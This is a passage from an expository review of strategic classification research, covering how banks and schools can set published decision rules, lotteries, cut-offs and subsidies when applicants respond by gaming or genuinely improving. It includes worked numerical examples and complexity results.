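Efthymiou and colleagues also model people who are unsure about the rule or the strength of the causal links. These people put more effort into features they expect to matter more, and less into features whose effect they are less sure of. In the case study, simulated patients who knew the rule well put most of their effort into lifestyle changes, although the rules gave no direct weight to lifestyle. As uncertainty about the rule grew, patients shifted their effort towards treating the measured conditions. A change in diet affects several conditions at once, so its effect on the score depends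 on several uncertain weights.

These results come from simulations, and the strengths of the links are doubtful. The strengths come from a survey that asked experts how likely each link was to be causal, so they measure the experts' confidence rather than the size of the effect.

### Does the decision-maker know how effort becomes features?

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the decision-maker knows how effort affects features, and they call this assumption important. Harris and colleagues make the same assumption and also assume that the decision-maker knows how much effort carries over. Tang and colleagues relax the first assumption only in part, because their decision-maker still knows the results and costs of some actions.

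The classroom example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose that studying still adds 2 to each mark and cheating still adds 3 to the test mark, but copying has become easier and now adds 5 to the homework mark. With equal weights, copying earns 2.5 and studying earns 2, so the student copies. The teacher can correct this by lowering the weight on homework to 35%, so that copying earns 1.75, cheating 1.95 and studying 2. This weight keeps the student studying until copying adds more than about 5.7. Once copying adds more than 6, no monotone rule can make her study, and the teacher would need to change the homework itself.

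A teacher who is unsure about the rate for copying but confident about the rate for cheating on the test can therefore reduce the risk by giving homework less weight. If she is unsure about both rates, moving weight away from one mark makes the other more tempting to fake.

The teacher may not be able to detect her mistake from marks alone. A student who spends 12 units of effort on studying gets 24 on both the test and the homework. At the original rates, a student with 16 units gets the same marks by spending half on cheating and half on copying. Very uneven marks may make the teacher suspicious, but similar marks on the two don't show that a student has studied. To estimate the rates, she needs evidence about effort itself, such as supervised work or records of how students spend their time.

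## Which published rule serves the decision-maker best?

A bank mostly cares about profit, so its applicants' efforts matter to it only because they change how many loans get repaid. Tsirtsis and colleagues work out which published policy earns a bank the most once everyone has responded to it, still assuming that P(y=1|x) stays fixed.

The bank's average profit per applicant is

u(π, γ) = Σⱼ P(xⱼ|π) × π(xⱼ) × [P(y=1|xⱼ) − γ],

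where the sum runs over every possible set of features and γ is again the cost of making a loan in units of repaid loans. To find P(xⱼ|π), the share of applicants who have features xⱼ after responding, the bank works out the best response of the people at each original set of features xᵢ, and adds up the shares P(xᵢ) of all those who end up at xⱼ.

If nobody changed in response to the rule, the bank would lend to everyone whose chance of repaying was at least γ. When people do respond, the bank can earn more by refusing some profitable applicants, because the refusal gives them a reason to become more profitable. Tsirtsis and colleagues illustrate this with two features and vary how hard they are to change. When change is hard, the best policy is to accept many combinations of features. As change gets easier, the best policy is to accept only a few combinations with high repayment rates,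 and people move to those.

### Three groups of applicants

The paper's main example has three groups of applicants and γ = 0.1, so every loan is profitable on average. (The names of the groups are added here.)

| Group | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A loan is worth 1 to the applicant. Moving from the bottom group to the middle costs 0.3, as does moving from the middle to the top, but moving from the bottom to the top costs 1.2, more than the loan is worth. Moving down is free, and applicants who are indifferent between two moves choose the one that makes them more likely to repay.

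Tsirtsis and colleagues searched all the policies and found that the best one always accepts the top group, accepts the middle group with probability 0.7 and rejects the bottom group. The results below are calculated from the paper's numbers. The last column is the applicants' average chance of a loan minus what they spend.

| Chance of a loan (top, middle, bottom) | Profit | Average qualification | Benefit net of cost |
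|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

If the bank accepts everyone, nobody moves. If it rejects only the bottom group, those applicants move up to the middle, and profit rises from 0.48 to 0.63. The middle group has no reason to move because it already gets loans. If the bank accepts only the top group, the middle group moves up, but the bottom group stays where it is because reaching the top is too hard.

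Under the best policy, both groups move up. An applicant in the middle group can stay and have a 0.7 chance of a loan, or pay 0.3 to move to the top and be certain of one. Both options are worth 0.7 to her, and she moves up. An applicant in the bottom group can pay 0.3 to move to the middle and have a 0.7 chance of a loan, so he gains 0.4 by moving. Half of all applicants end up in the top group and half in the middle. Average qualification reaches 0.85, the most any rule could achieve here, because nobody in the bottom group would pay 1.2 to reach the top.

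Applicants' average benefit net of cost is 0.58 under this policy, compared with 1.00 if the bank accepted everyone. In a later account of the work, *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, Tsirtsis (2025) argues that self-improvement may still spare people larger losses later, such as being dismissed for poor work. The model doesn't include these avoided losses, so it can't show whether they would make up for the difference.

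The probability of 0.7 also fails if the bank has even slightly underestimated the cost of moving from the middle to the top. If that cost is actually 0.31, the middle group stays where it is, and profit drops to about 0.47, less than the bank would earn by accepting everyone. A bank unsure of the cost could publish 0.65 instead. The middle group would still move as long as the cost was no more than 0.35, and the bank would earn 0.645, still more than under any rule without a lottery.

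### Why there is no general shortcut

Policies are easy to compare when there are only three groups, but a bank that records d features with n possible values each has to choose a probability for each of the m = nᵈ combinations of feature values. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable policy is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can always find it in time polynomial in m.

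The proof turns satisfiability, a well-known logic problem, into a lending problem. In satisfiability, the task is to find out whether a list of conditions on true-or-false statements, such as "A is true or B is false", can all hold at once. In the lending version, each statement has two sets of features, one for "true" and one for "false", and the costs make it most profitable to accept exactly one of them. Each condition becomes a small group of applicants who can move for free to the sets of features that would satisfy it. The bank earns money from this group only if it accepts one of those sets. A bank that knew its most profitable policy would therefore also know whether all the conditions could hold at once.

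Hardt and colleagues had already proved a similar result for accuracy when every change is gaming. The lending result shows that the problem is still hard when every change is an improvement and the bank knows all the costs and repayment rates. Both theorems concern the worst case, so a particular bank's problem may still be easy, especially if the bank summarises each applicant in a few numbers.

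### A staircase of probabilities

The search becomes much narrower if costs are outcome-monotonic, so that only moves to a better qualification cost anything, and additive, so that a long climb costs the same as its steps taken separately. Number the sets of features from the most to the least qualified. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that some most profitable policy accepts the first set with certainty and then, for each later set i whose applicants are worth lending to, uses one of only two values:

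π(xᵢ) = π(xᵢ₋₁), or π(xᵢ) = max{0, π(xᵢ₋₁) − c(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁)}.

From each place to the one below it, the probability of getting a loan either stays level or drops by exactly the cost of moving back up. A smaller drop would not persuade anyone to climb, so the bank would do better to keep the probability level and make more loans at a profit. If the drop were larger, the bank could reduce it to the cost of the move without losing anything, because people would still climb. People therefore climb until they reach a level stretch, where the cost of going further would not raise their probability of getting a loan.

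The costs in the three-group example aren't additive, because moving from the bottom to the top costs twice as much as the two steps together. Suppose instead that moving from the bottom costs 1.2 to the middle and 1.5 to the top. Only four policies then need checking, and their profits are again calculated here.

| Chance of a loan (top, middle, bottom) | Profit |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.480 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.330 |
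| 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.555 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.450 |

The best policy is again a lottery, but for a different reason. Improving isn't worthwhile for the bottom group, so the bank would like to accept those applicants as they are while still getting the middle group to improve. But applicants can move down freely, so if the bank accepted the whole bottom group, applicants in the middle group would join it instead of improving. To prevent this, the bank rejects three in ten of the bottom group at random.

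With two choices at each step, there are about half a million candidate policies for twenty sets of features worth lending to, and each further set doubles the number. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore use dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and stores the answers for use in larger parts. Their method starts at the lower end of the staircase, finds good ways to continue below each possible stretch, and attaches the stored results to longer staircases.

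Attaching a stored piece lowers all its probabilities, and some would fall below zero. The method has to adjust those, which can change people's responses, so it sometimes needs another round. Its running time grows at most with the fourth power of m, the number of sets, so doubling m multiplies the limit by 16.

No one has proved that the method finds the best policy, or even comes within a known distance of it. Tsirtsis conjectures that the problem is NP-hard even with additive, outcome-monotonic costs, because the profit from keeping one step level depends on the height of all the others.

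### Changing one probability at a time

If costs don't follow these patterns, the best policy may offer worse terms to better risks. In another version of the three-group example, moving down also costs something, and the bottom group can't afford to move at all. The best policy then accepts the top and bottom groups with certainty and the middle group with probability 0.7 or less. The middle group moves to the top, so nobody is refused, and the bank earns 0.60. A bank that never gave a less qualified group the better chance could earn at most 0.555. (Both profits are calculated from the paper's numbers.)

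For general costs, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a local search.

1. Start with a policy that rejects everyone.
2. Take one set of features and hold the probabilities for all the others fixed.
3. Try the values at which somebody's best response would change, and keep the most profitable one.
4. Do the same for every other set of features.
5. Repeat until a full pass brings no increase in profit.

In the original three-group example, this finds the best policy in one pass. It sets the top group's probability to 1, then the middle group's to 0.7, and leaves the bottom group's at 0.

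In general the search guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no change to a single probability can improve. In the example with additive costs, accepting everyone is a local optimum with a profit of 0.48. If the bank lowers only the middle group's probability, those applicants move down to the bottom group. If it lowers only the bottom group's, it loses profitable loans and nobody improves. It has to lower both to reach 0.555. Starting from a policy that rejects everyone avoids this local optimum in this example, but a bank that already accepted everyone and changed one probability at a time would stay at 0.48.

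An early version of the paper claimed that the search reaches a local optimum in polynomial time. Profit rises with every change, so the search can't visit the same policy twice, and the number of policies limits the number of steps. But the paper counted mᵏ policies when each of m probabilities can take k values. The correct count is kᵐ, which grows exponentially with m. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped the polynomial-time claim and state only that the search converges to a locally optimal policy.

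*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a fast guarantee is possible. It proves that finding a locally optimal rule is PLS-hard in the model of Hardt and colleagues, where the aim is accuracy and every change is gaming. A rule is locally optimal if no reversal of its decision for a single set of features would make it more accurate. PLS is a class of problems in which checking for a better neighbouring solution is quick, but reaching a solution with no better neighbour may take a very large number of steps. Unless every problem in the class can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can always find a locally optimal rule.

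Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a network's points into two sides so that the lines between the sides carry as much weight as possible. Accepting a set of features corresponds to putting a point on one side, and the gain in accuracy matches the gain in weight. The theorem holds even if the decision-maker knows everyone's correct label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. It doesn't settle the bank's case, since the bank maximises profit and may use lotteries, but it shows that this kind of problem isn't always easy even when a local optimum is enough.

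### Tests on simulated and real data

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested their methods on simulated populations with a single feature. They drew the chance of success at each value of the feature at random between 0 and 1, and set γ to 0.3. When costs were additive, people could reach on average at most a tenth of the values. They repeated each test 100 times.

The dynamic programme earned almost as much as the true optimum wherever that optimum could be computed. It consistently earned more than the local search, was faster, and rarely needed more than two rounds. With general costs, where most moves were impossible and the rest had random costs, the local search and the best simple cut-off performed best. A cut-off that accounts for people's responses may therefore capture much of the available profit. In both settings, a cut-off that ignored those responses did badly.

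The other test used records of 30,000 credit-card holders, with y showing whether each would avoid default the following month. The researchers sorted people's financial features into 100 clusters and combined these with marital status, four age groups and four levels of education, giving 3,200 sets of features. A standard statistical model predicted repayment with 80.4% accuracy. The researchers set γ to 0.85, the median chance of repaying, so that a bank would accept half the population if people did not respond to its rule.

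The cost of a move was α times the largest change in percentile on any financial feature. With α = 10, for example, a card holder could move at most ten percentiles before the cost exceeded the value of acceptance. Nobody could change their age, education or marital status, or erase a record of late payments. These limits split the population into groups that the search could handle separately, since a 30-year-old can't move to the features of a 60-year-old. They also mean that the resulting policies can treat people differently because of their age or marital status, which a real lender may not be allowed to do.

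The local search produced more profit than both the best cut-off and the rule that ignored responses. Its relative advantage over the cut-off was greatest when change was difficult. Profit rose as change became easier, and more people were accepted at every level of difficulty tested than if nobody had responded.

The records came from real card holders, but their responses were simulated. The simulation assumed that people moved exactly as the model predicted and that their chance of repaying changed to match. The records also covered only people the bank had already accepted, so they provide little evidence about applicants it would have turned down.

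Tsirtsis later tested what happens when the bank has inaccurate information by adding errors to the repayment rates and costs it used, with α = 3.3. In a separate test, he set each person's chance of repaying between its old and new values, as if part of every change were gaming. The local search made less profit in each case, but still more than either cut-off unless the errors were exceptionally large or nearly all the changes were gaming. This is encouraging, although all the simulated card holders still responded optimally to the published policy.

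### Lotteries that stop people moving

In the three-group example, the lottery gets people to improve. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a lottery can also discourage gaming, in a model where no change a person makes affects their qualification.

Suppose half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, the highest possible, while the other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. Being accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and cheating to raise a score from 1 to 2 takes effort equivalent to 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts only applicants with a score of 2, all the unqualified applicants cheat and get in. Without a lottery, the decision-maker can only accept everyone or reject everyone, and is right half the time. Suppose it instead accepts everyone with a score of 2 and a random half of those with a score of 1.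 Cheating then gains an applicant only 0.5, which is no more than the effort it takes, so nobody cheats and the decision-maker is right 75% of the time.

The lottery helps accuracy here because the decision-maker can't set a cut-off above 2, the top of the scale. In the school example, where each point costs 0.05 and scores go up to 100, a cut-off of 80 prevents every mistake that gaming would cause, without a lottery. But applicants who were qualified from the start spend the equivalent of 105 places to reach it.

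Braverman and Garg therefore also measure a rule's efficiency, which is its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. They prove that if lowering one's score is free and changing it in one step never costs more than doing so in stages, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their features. Under that rule, the chance of acceptance rises with the score, but never by more than the cost of the extra points. The result can fail if the decision-maker gives people's spending less weight than accuracy.

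The school could follow this advice by admitting nobody with 50 points or fewer, admitting everyone with 70 or more, and raising the chance of admission by 0.05 for each point in between. By calculation, the school would make 50 mistakes on average, and no applicant would spend anything. Whether that is better than a cut-off of 80 depends on how the school weighs 50 mistakes against spending worth 105 places. If applicants gained the extra points through real learning, this lottery would remove their reason to learn.

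*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the idea to rules with many features. The decision-maker publishes several rules and draws one at random for each applicant. The best mixture of rules is at least as accurate as the best single rule, because a single rule is a mixture with only one member. It can be more accurate when satisfying every rule at once would take people too much effort or money. With two equally likely rules, satisfying only one gives a 50% chance of acceptance, so a change is no longer worthwhile if the effort and money it takes amount to between half and all of the value of acceptance.

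In one constructed example, mixing two rules reduced the error rate from 43% to 34%. On three real datasets with simulated gaming, an even mixture of two decision trees (rules that sort people by a series of questions) beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little. Geary and Gouk also found that keeping a single rule secret can work better than a mixture while people act alone, but the secret rule loses its advantage once they pool a few observations. The mixture doesn't, because everything about it is already public except which rule will be drawn next.

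Lotteries aren't always best when people really improve. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies a model in which people can invest in raising a single characteristic that the decision-maker values. In the model, random selection encourages investment, especially among those who already rank highly, but a pass-fail rule still serves the decision-maker best. This doesn't contradict the three-group example, which proves only that a lottery is sometimes the most profitable rule.

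### Defending a lottery and keeping to it

A profitable lottery may still be hard to defend to the people it rejects. Under the best policy in the three-group example, everyone in the bottom group moves to the middle at a cost of 0.3, and three in ten of them, or 15% of all applicants, are then refused. Each refused applicant did what the rule encouraged, would have been a profitable customer, and has the same features as others who got a loan. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical applicants to receive identical decisions.

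Some decision-makers could avoid the problem by dividing the benefit. If a loan's value to the applicant and its profit to the bank are both proportional to its size, a loan of 70% of the full amount has the same effect in the model as a 70% chance of a full loan. The bank could then offer everyone in the middle group the smaller loan. Employers and universities can't divide a job or a place in this way.

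The bank also has to keep to the best policy after applicants have responded to it. By then, everyone now in the middle group is worth lending to, and the bank would earn 0.75 instead of 0.66 by accepting them all. But if applicants expect it to do this, the original middle group has no reason to move up, and profit falls to 0.63. Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this for accuracy under the cost conditions described above. Whenever a lottery is more accurate than every rule without one, the decision-maker could increase accuracy further by abandoning the lottery after people have responded.

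Competition weakens the incentive a lottery gives people to improve, even if every bank follows its published rule. If two banks each accept the middle group with probability 0.7 and make their draws separately, an applicant who tries both has a 91% chance of at least one loan. Reaching the top group is then no longer worth an effort of 0.3. To restore the original incentive, the banks would have to coordinate so that each accepted only about 45% of the middle group. The same problem arises if a single bank lets people reapply.

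Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead, for example by restricting which facts institutions may see. An applicant who games a noisy score can't be sure of passing, so a simple cut-off can discourage gaming much as a lottery does. They give examples in which a cut-off applied to noisy scores produces more accurate decisions than one applied to exact scores. The decision-maker doesn't have to promise to ignore anything it knows. A regulator can also control what information is available more easily than it can check that a bank really chose its refusals at random.

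## Which published rule raises people's qualifications most?

A bank looks for the most profitable rule, but a school authority or public health agency may care more about how much the whole population improves. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) look for the published rule that gives a population the highest average quality once everyone has responded to it.

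The decision-maker in their model sees only some of the features that matter. An insurer may know how hard a customer brakes, for example, but not how often she drives when tired. True quality is a weighted sum of all a person's features, visible and hidden. Every change is real improvement, and it costs c times the straight-line distance between the old features and the new ones.

### Choosing the weights

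Suppose the reward rises steadily with the score, as when an insurer lowers the premium a little for each extra point. The best linear rule then gives each visible feature its true weight and leaves out the hidden ones. If quality is 3 × maths + 2 × writing + 2 × persistence, and nobody can observe persistence, the rule should weight maths and writing 3 to 2. In mathematical terms, this is a projection of the true weights onto the visible features.

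With straight-line costs, people change their features in proportion to the rule's weights. One unit of movement then raises quality by 3.61 if the weights are 3 to 2, by 3.54 if they are equal, and by 3 if only maths counts. No weights on the two visible features raise it by more than 3.61. To find the 3-to-2 rule, the decision-maker needs only the true weights and no data about the population.

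The theorem establishes what people should work on but gives little information about how much they will do. In the model, reward and cost both grow in proportion to the distance moved, so people either stay where they are or improve without limit.

### Why a cut-off is harder

A rule that only accepts or rejects gives no reward for partial progress. If acceptance is worth 1, the only people who move are those within a distance of 1/c below the cut-off. The average gain in quality is therefore

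(gain in quality per unit of movement) × (average distance moved),

where people who stay put count as moving zero. The second factor depends on where people start.

In the earlier school example, ten applicants start at each score from 0 to 100, and each can add up to 20 points. If the added points reflect real improvement, a cut-off of 60 raises scores by a total of 2,100 points. A cut-off of 5 raises them by only 150, because nearly everyone already meets it. If everyone started below 40, nobody could reach a cut-off of 60, so it would not raise any scores.

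The projected weights can also produce far less improvement than another rule would. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, quality depends equally on two visible features, say writing and maths, and one hidden feature. Everyone has the same writing score, while maths scores are spread evenly over a range 20 times as wide as the furthest anyone can move. The projected weights give a cut-off on the sum of the two scores, which motivates only 7% of people, and they move half as far as they could on average. A cut-off on writing alone, set just within reach, makes everyone move the full distance, and the total gain is 20 times as large.

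Haghtalab and colleagues therefore search for the weights and the cut-off together.

1. Choose how closely the rule's weights should agree with the true weights.
2. Among the rules with that level of agreement, find the one with the most people within reach below its cut-off.
3. Consider that rule, and the same rule with its cut-off raised by half the distance people can move.
4. Repeat for other levels of agreement, and keep the rule that produces the largest gain.

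This procedure achieves at least a quarter of the largest possible gain, minus a small error that the decision-maker can choose. The quarter comes from step 3, which ensures that at least half of the people within reach move at least half the maximum distance. If at least half of them start in the lower half of the band below the cut-off, those people already move that far. Otherwise, raising the cut-off puts the people from the upper half of the band in the lower half of the new band, so they move that far instead.

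The guarantee requires some random variation in people's features, so that a slight change in the rule cannot change the result abruptly. It also requires a tool for solving step 2. Many versions of that problem are hard in the worst case, although Haghtalab and colleagues argue that existing software works well in practice. Without such a tool, the decision-maker can keep the projected weights and choose only the cut-off, which guarantees 1/(4rc) of the best gain, where r is the radius of the region containing everyone's features. If people can move a tenth of that radius, the fraction is 1/40.

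### Why adding a goal can reduce improvement

A single cut-off motivates only the people just below it, so a school might set several goals. In *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) study a vocational school that offers projects at different levels of difficulty. Each student raises their actual skill to the nearest level above it, if that level is within reach, and then stops.

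Suppose the school in the earlier example awards certificates at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Everyone below 100 now has a goal within reach, and scores rise by a total of 10,500 points instead of 2,100. If the school adds certificates at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the total falls to 5,500, because people who would have climbed up to 20 points now climb at most 10.

To find the best set of goals, the school has to consider as possible goals only each student's current skill level and the highest level that student can reach. The school could raise a goal at any other level slightly, and every student aiming for it would still reach it and improve a little more. Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that finds the best set in time proportional to the cube of the number of students.

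Serving several groups at once is harder, because a goal that suits beginners can stop more advanced students early. If the school works out the best goals for each group separately and publishes them all, one group may gain almost nothing. When everyone can improve by the same amount, some set of goals gives each of g groups at least 1/(16g³) of what it could gain from goals designed for it alone. For two groups that fraction is 1/128, and an example shows that no guarantee can exceed 1/2. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* lists closing this gap as an open problem. If people differ in how much they can improve, no such guarantee is possible.

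These results depend on people valuing every goal equally and considering only the next one. An employer who paid much more for the higher grades would give people a reason to aim for a higher goal than the nearest one.

### Accepting only people who really qualify

If people can game the rule as well as improve, the decision-maker also has to consider which response each criterion will produce. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) starts with a list of criteria the decision-maker could publish. Anyone who meets a published criterion is accepted, so each person chooses the one that is easiest for them to meet. Some people become qualified by meeting it, while others only appear qualified, and the decision-maker cannot tell them apart.

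The aim is to accept as many truly qualified people as possible without accepting anyone else. A simple method achieves it.

1. Start with every criterion on the list.
2. Find a person whose cheapest remaining criterion is one they would meet by gaming, and delete that criterion.
3. Repeat until nobody games.

Suppose a college could award a diploma for a portfolio, an exam or a project. Ana can buy a portfolio at a cost of 0.2, cheat in the exam for 0.4 or do an honest project for 0.6. Ben can do an honest portfolio for 0.3 or an honest project for 0.7. Cara can qualify only by studying for the exam, for 0.5. Ana would buy a portfolio, so the college removes that option. She would then cheat in the exam, so the college removes that too. Ana and Ben now do honest projects, and Cara gets no diploma.

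The method never deletes a criterion that it could have kept. When the college deletes the portfolio, the portfolio is Ana's easiest remaining option, so it would also be her easiest in any smaller set that included it. The final set is therefore the largest one that nobody games. Everyone who could qualify under some other set that nobody games also qualifies under this one, with the least possible effort.

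Refusing to accept even one unqualified person can greatly reduce how many people become qualified. If ten students were in Cara's position, the college could offer both the exam and the project, let Ana cheat, and end up with 11 qualified graduates instead of two. But Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best set of criteria becomes NP-hard once the decision-maker allows up to k false acceptances. In the proof, each criterion admits exactly one person who games it, along with a particular group of people who improve. The decision-maker must then choose k groups that together contain as many people as possible, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

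The problem can be NP-hard even with no false acceptances if the decision-maker has to invent the criteria. Ahmadi and colleagues show this for a model in which people can raise some features only by improving and others only by gaming. If improving is the easiest way to raise the score, the decision-maker can publish the true standard. If gaming is easiest, the usual remedy, a higher cut-off, makes every decision correct but gives unqualified people no way to become qualified and be accepted. A well-chosen set of combined targets might do better, but even deciding whether some set would get everyone to qualify honestly is NP-hard.

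The method for a fixed list also works with a sample of people. With 20 criteria, about 340 people are enough to come within 5 percentage points of the best share of honest acceptances, with at most 5% false acceptances, at 95% confidence. This requires the decision-maker to know every sampled person's options and costs. If it can only see which criterion each person chose and test whether they are qualified, about 2,400 people are enough. In that case, the decision-maker publishes all the criteria, observes 120 people at a time, and deletes a criterion whenever someone who used it fails the test.

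### When to lower the cut-off

In the models so far, people know exactly what score their effort will produce, unlike a student deciding whether to study or to pay someone else to sit an exam. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) assume that unqualified people know only how scores are distributed. If they cheat, they get a score drawn from the distribution for qualified people, but the decision-maker catches and rejects them with probability ε. If they make an honest effort, they succeed with probability q, becoming qualified and getting a score from the same distribution. If they fail, their score improves only slightly. The costs of both options vary between people but don't depend on their distance from the cut-off.

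The decision-maker gains from accepting qualified people and loses equally from accepting others. Xie and colleagues prove that it should set a lower cut-off than it would if it ignored people's responses, provided that two conditions hold:

- At some cut-off, at least half of the unqualified people prefer honest effort to cheating.
- Honest effort succeeds often enough. How often depends on the population and the costs.

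Lowering the cut-off further can shift more people from cheating to honest effort. If q + ε is at least 1, the share who cheat always rises with the cut-off. At a very high cut-off, neither option gets many people accepted, so honest effort loses its advantage. If q + ε is below 1, cheating is most common at some intermediate cut-off, and lowering the cut-off is sure to reduce cheating only if the cut-off is already below that level.

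Xie and colleagues simulated these responses with American credit scores, setting q to 0.3 and ε to 0.5. Among unqualified white borrowers, 33% cheated when the lender ignored their responses, and 21% cheated under the most profitable cut-off. When the lender gave successful improvement one and a half times its normal weight, the share who cheated fell to 14%. The share who became qualified rose from about 20% to 26%, and the lender's gain stayed close to 0.70 throughout. Cheating also fell at each step in the three other racial groups.

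This test used assumed costs, and its model has every unqualified person either cheat or make an honest effort. The model therefore leaves out one of the main dangers of a badly placed cut-off, that people give up or do nothing, and it probably overstates how much improvement a lower cut-off would bring.

### Paying for part of the effort

Sometimes no cut-off will get people to improve, because gaming takes less money or effort. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, let the decision-maker publish a discount on certain actions along with the rule, such as cheaper tutoring for an admissions exam. People still choose whichever action raises their score most for the money or effort it takes, but the discount can change which action that is.

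Suppose an honest point costs 0.05 in the school example and a faked point costs 0.03. With a cut-off of 60, the 330 applicants who start between 27 and 59 all get in by faking points. The school could keep them out by raising the cut-off to 93, but none of them would become qualified. If it instead keeps the cut-off at 60 and pays slightly more than 0.02 towards each honest point, all 330 reach 60 honestly. The subsidy costs about 112 times what a place is worth to an applicant.

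A school that cares only about accuracy may prefer the higher cut-off, because it is free. Jin and colleagues therefore consider a third party, such as a government, that runs the subsidy for the public benefit and charges the decision-maker for the improvement. In either case, the discount has to apply to an action that teaches something. If people can collect it for attending a course without learning anything, the subsidy pays for gaming. Jin and colleagues show that subsidies for gaming are never worthwhile for the decision-maker.

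### Slow progress and repeated tests

Many qualifications take time to build, and people may not think a distant reward is worth the effort. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024), a person's skill is a number x between 0 and 1 that measures how closely they match an ideal candidate. They make one effort k at the start, and their skill then grows gradually according to

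1/xₜ² − 1 = (1/x₀² − 1) / (1 + k)²ᵗ,

where x₀ is their starting skill and t is the number of periods. Acceptance after H periods is worth 1/(1 + r)ᴴ, so a higher r means that waiting reduces its value more.

People who start too far below the cut-off don't try to improve. By the paper's formula, with a cut-off of 0.8, people try only if their starting skill is at least about 0.23 when r is 0.2, or about 0.52 when r is 0.5. Greater impatience (a higher r) also lowers the cut-off that produces the most improvement. If starting skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the best cut-off from about 0.84 to 0.72 and the average gain from about 0.17 to 0.04. Rewarding people sooner, or helping them learn faster, may therefore do more good than adjusting the cut-off.

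The paper's model also lets people fake progress. For high cut-offs, the paper proves that nobody does so if the chance of being caught exceeds a certain level. In a version where people forget part of what they learn, their effort is below 0.35 out of a maximum of 1, and their skill settles between its starting point and the ideal. They may therefore never reach a demanding standard.

Repeated tests can make honest effort worthwhile even when gaming each test is easier. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, model a series of levels that get harder and more rewarding. After each test a person moves up, moves down or, if the result is unclear, stays put. Skill gained through honest effort carries over to the next test, with some decay, whereas gaming has to be repeated for each test.

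Suppose people keep 80% of their skill from one test to the next, and raising a score by one point takes 3 units of effort through building skill or 1 unit through gaming. Someone who games needs 10 units of effort to score 10 on each test. Someone who has already built a skill level of 10 loses 2 points between tests and needs only 6 units of effort to regain them. Building skill therefore takes less effort in the long run, although a person who considered only the next test would game.

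Huang and colleagues design ladders that rise in small steps, so that a person who never games always has a reason to keep improving and does better in the long run than one who never improves. They find that other ladders favour gaming and let completely unqualified people reach very high levels. In their model the decision-maker changes the difficulty of the tests, rather than the weights of the tests as in the classroom model of Harris and colleagues.

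### Learning a rule from past cases

A decision-maker usually has to estimate the true standard from past cases, and errors in that estimate can do less harm when people can really improve. Suppose the school doesn't know that the standard is 60, and sets its cut-off at the lowest score of any qualified person in its records. Because people can add 20 points, any cut-off from 60 to 80 admits all the qualified applicants and nobody who is still unqualified. A random sample of 13 past applicants gives a 95% chance that the cut-off falls in that range. If nobody could change their score, the school would need about 300 for the same chance of finding exactly 60.

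*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples are enough to learn a rule when people can improve. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learned rule is very likely to be nearly right. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Attias and colleagues prove their bounds for a setting where each person's possible changes are fixed in advance, regardless of the rule, and a person's new features fully determine whether they are qualified.

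*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* instead assumes, like Tsirtsis and colleagues, that a given set of features always carries the same probability of success. If the decision-maker knows those probabilities, the number of examples it needs to learn a nearly optimal linear rule grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The paper's formula is very cautious, requiring about 20 million examples for ten features to come within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate with 95% confidence. If the decision-maker has to estimate the probabilities, the bound on its error grows with the largest mistake in those estimates.

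When the probabilities are too hard to estimate, the paper recommends assuming that all change is gaming. It proves that the best linear rule under that assumption is at least as accurate as the best rule that ignores people's responses, even though people really improve. Suppose the chance of success equals the score in per cent, and people can add up to 20 points. A school that ignores responses uses a cut-off of 50. Everyone who climbs to 50 has an even chance of success, so accepting them is wrong half the time. If the cut-off is 70, those people cannot reach it, so they stay below 50 and the school rejects them, which is wrong less than half the time. The people who do climb to 70 become more likely to succeed.

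This advice concerns accuracy, and following it can lead to less improvement. If 70 people start at 35 and 30 start at 65, the cut-off of 70 leads to fewer mistakes on average than the cut-off of 50 (33.5 rather than 45.5), but it raises the expected number of qualified people by only 1.5 rather than 10.5.

The paper's experiments show the same conflict. They use simulated responses on four real datasets and one artificial one. Each cell gives the error rate, followed by the number of people who became qualified.

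| Dataset | Rule that ignores responses | Rule that assumes gaming | Rule that allows for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4%, 153 | 15.5%, 128 | 15.8%, 104 |
| HELOC (credit) | 38.9%, 35 | 32.5%, 17 | 22.0%, 47 |
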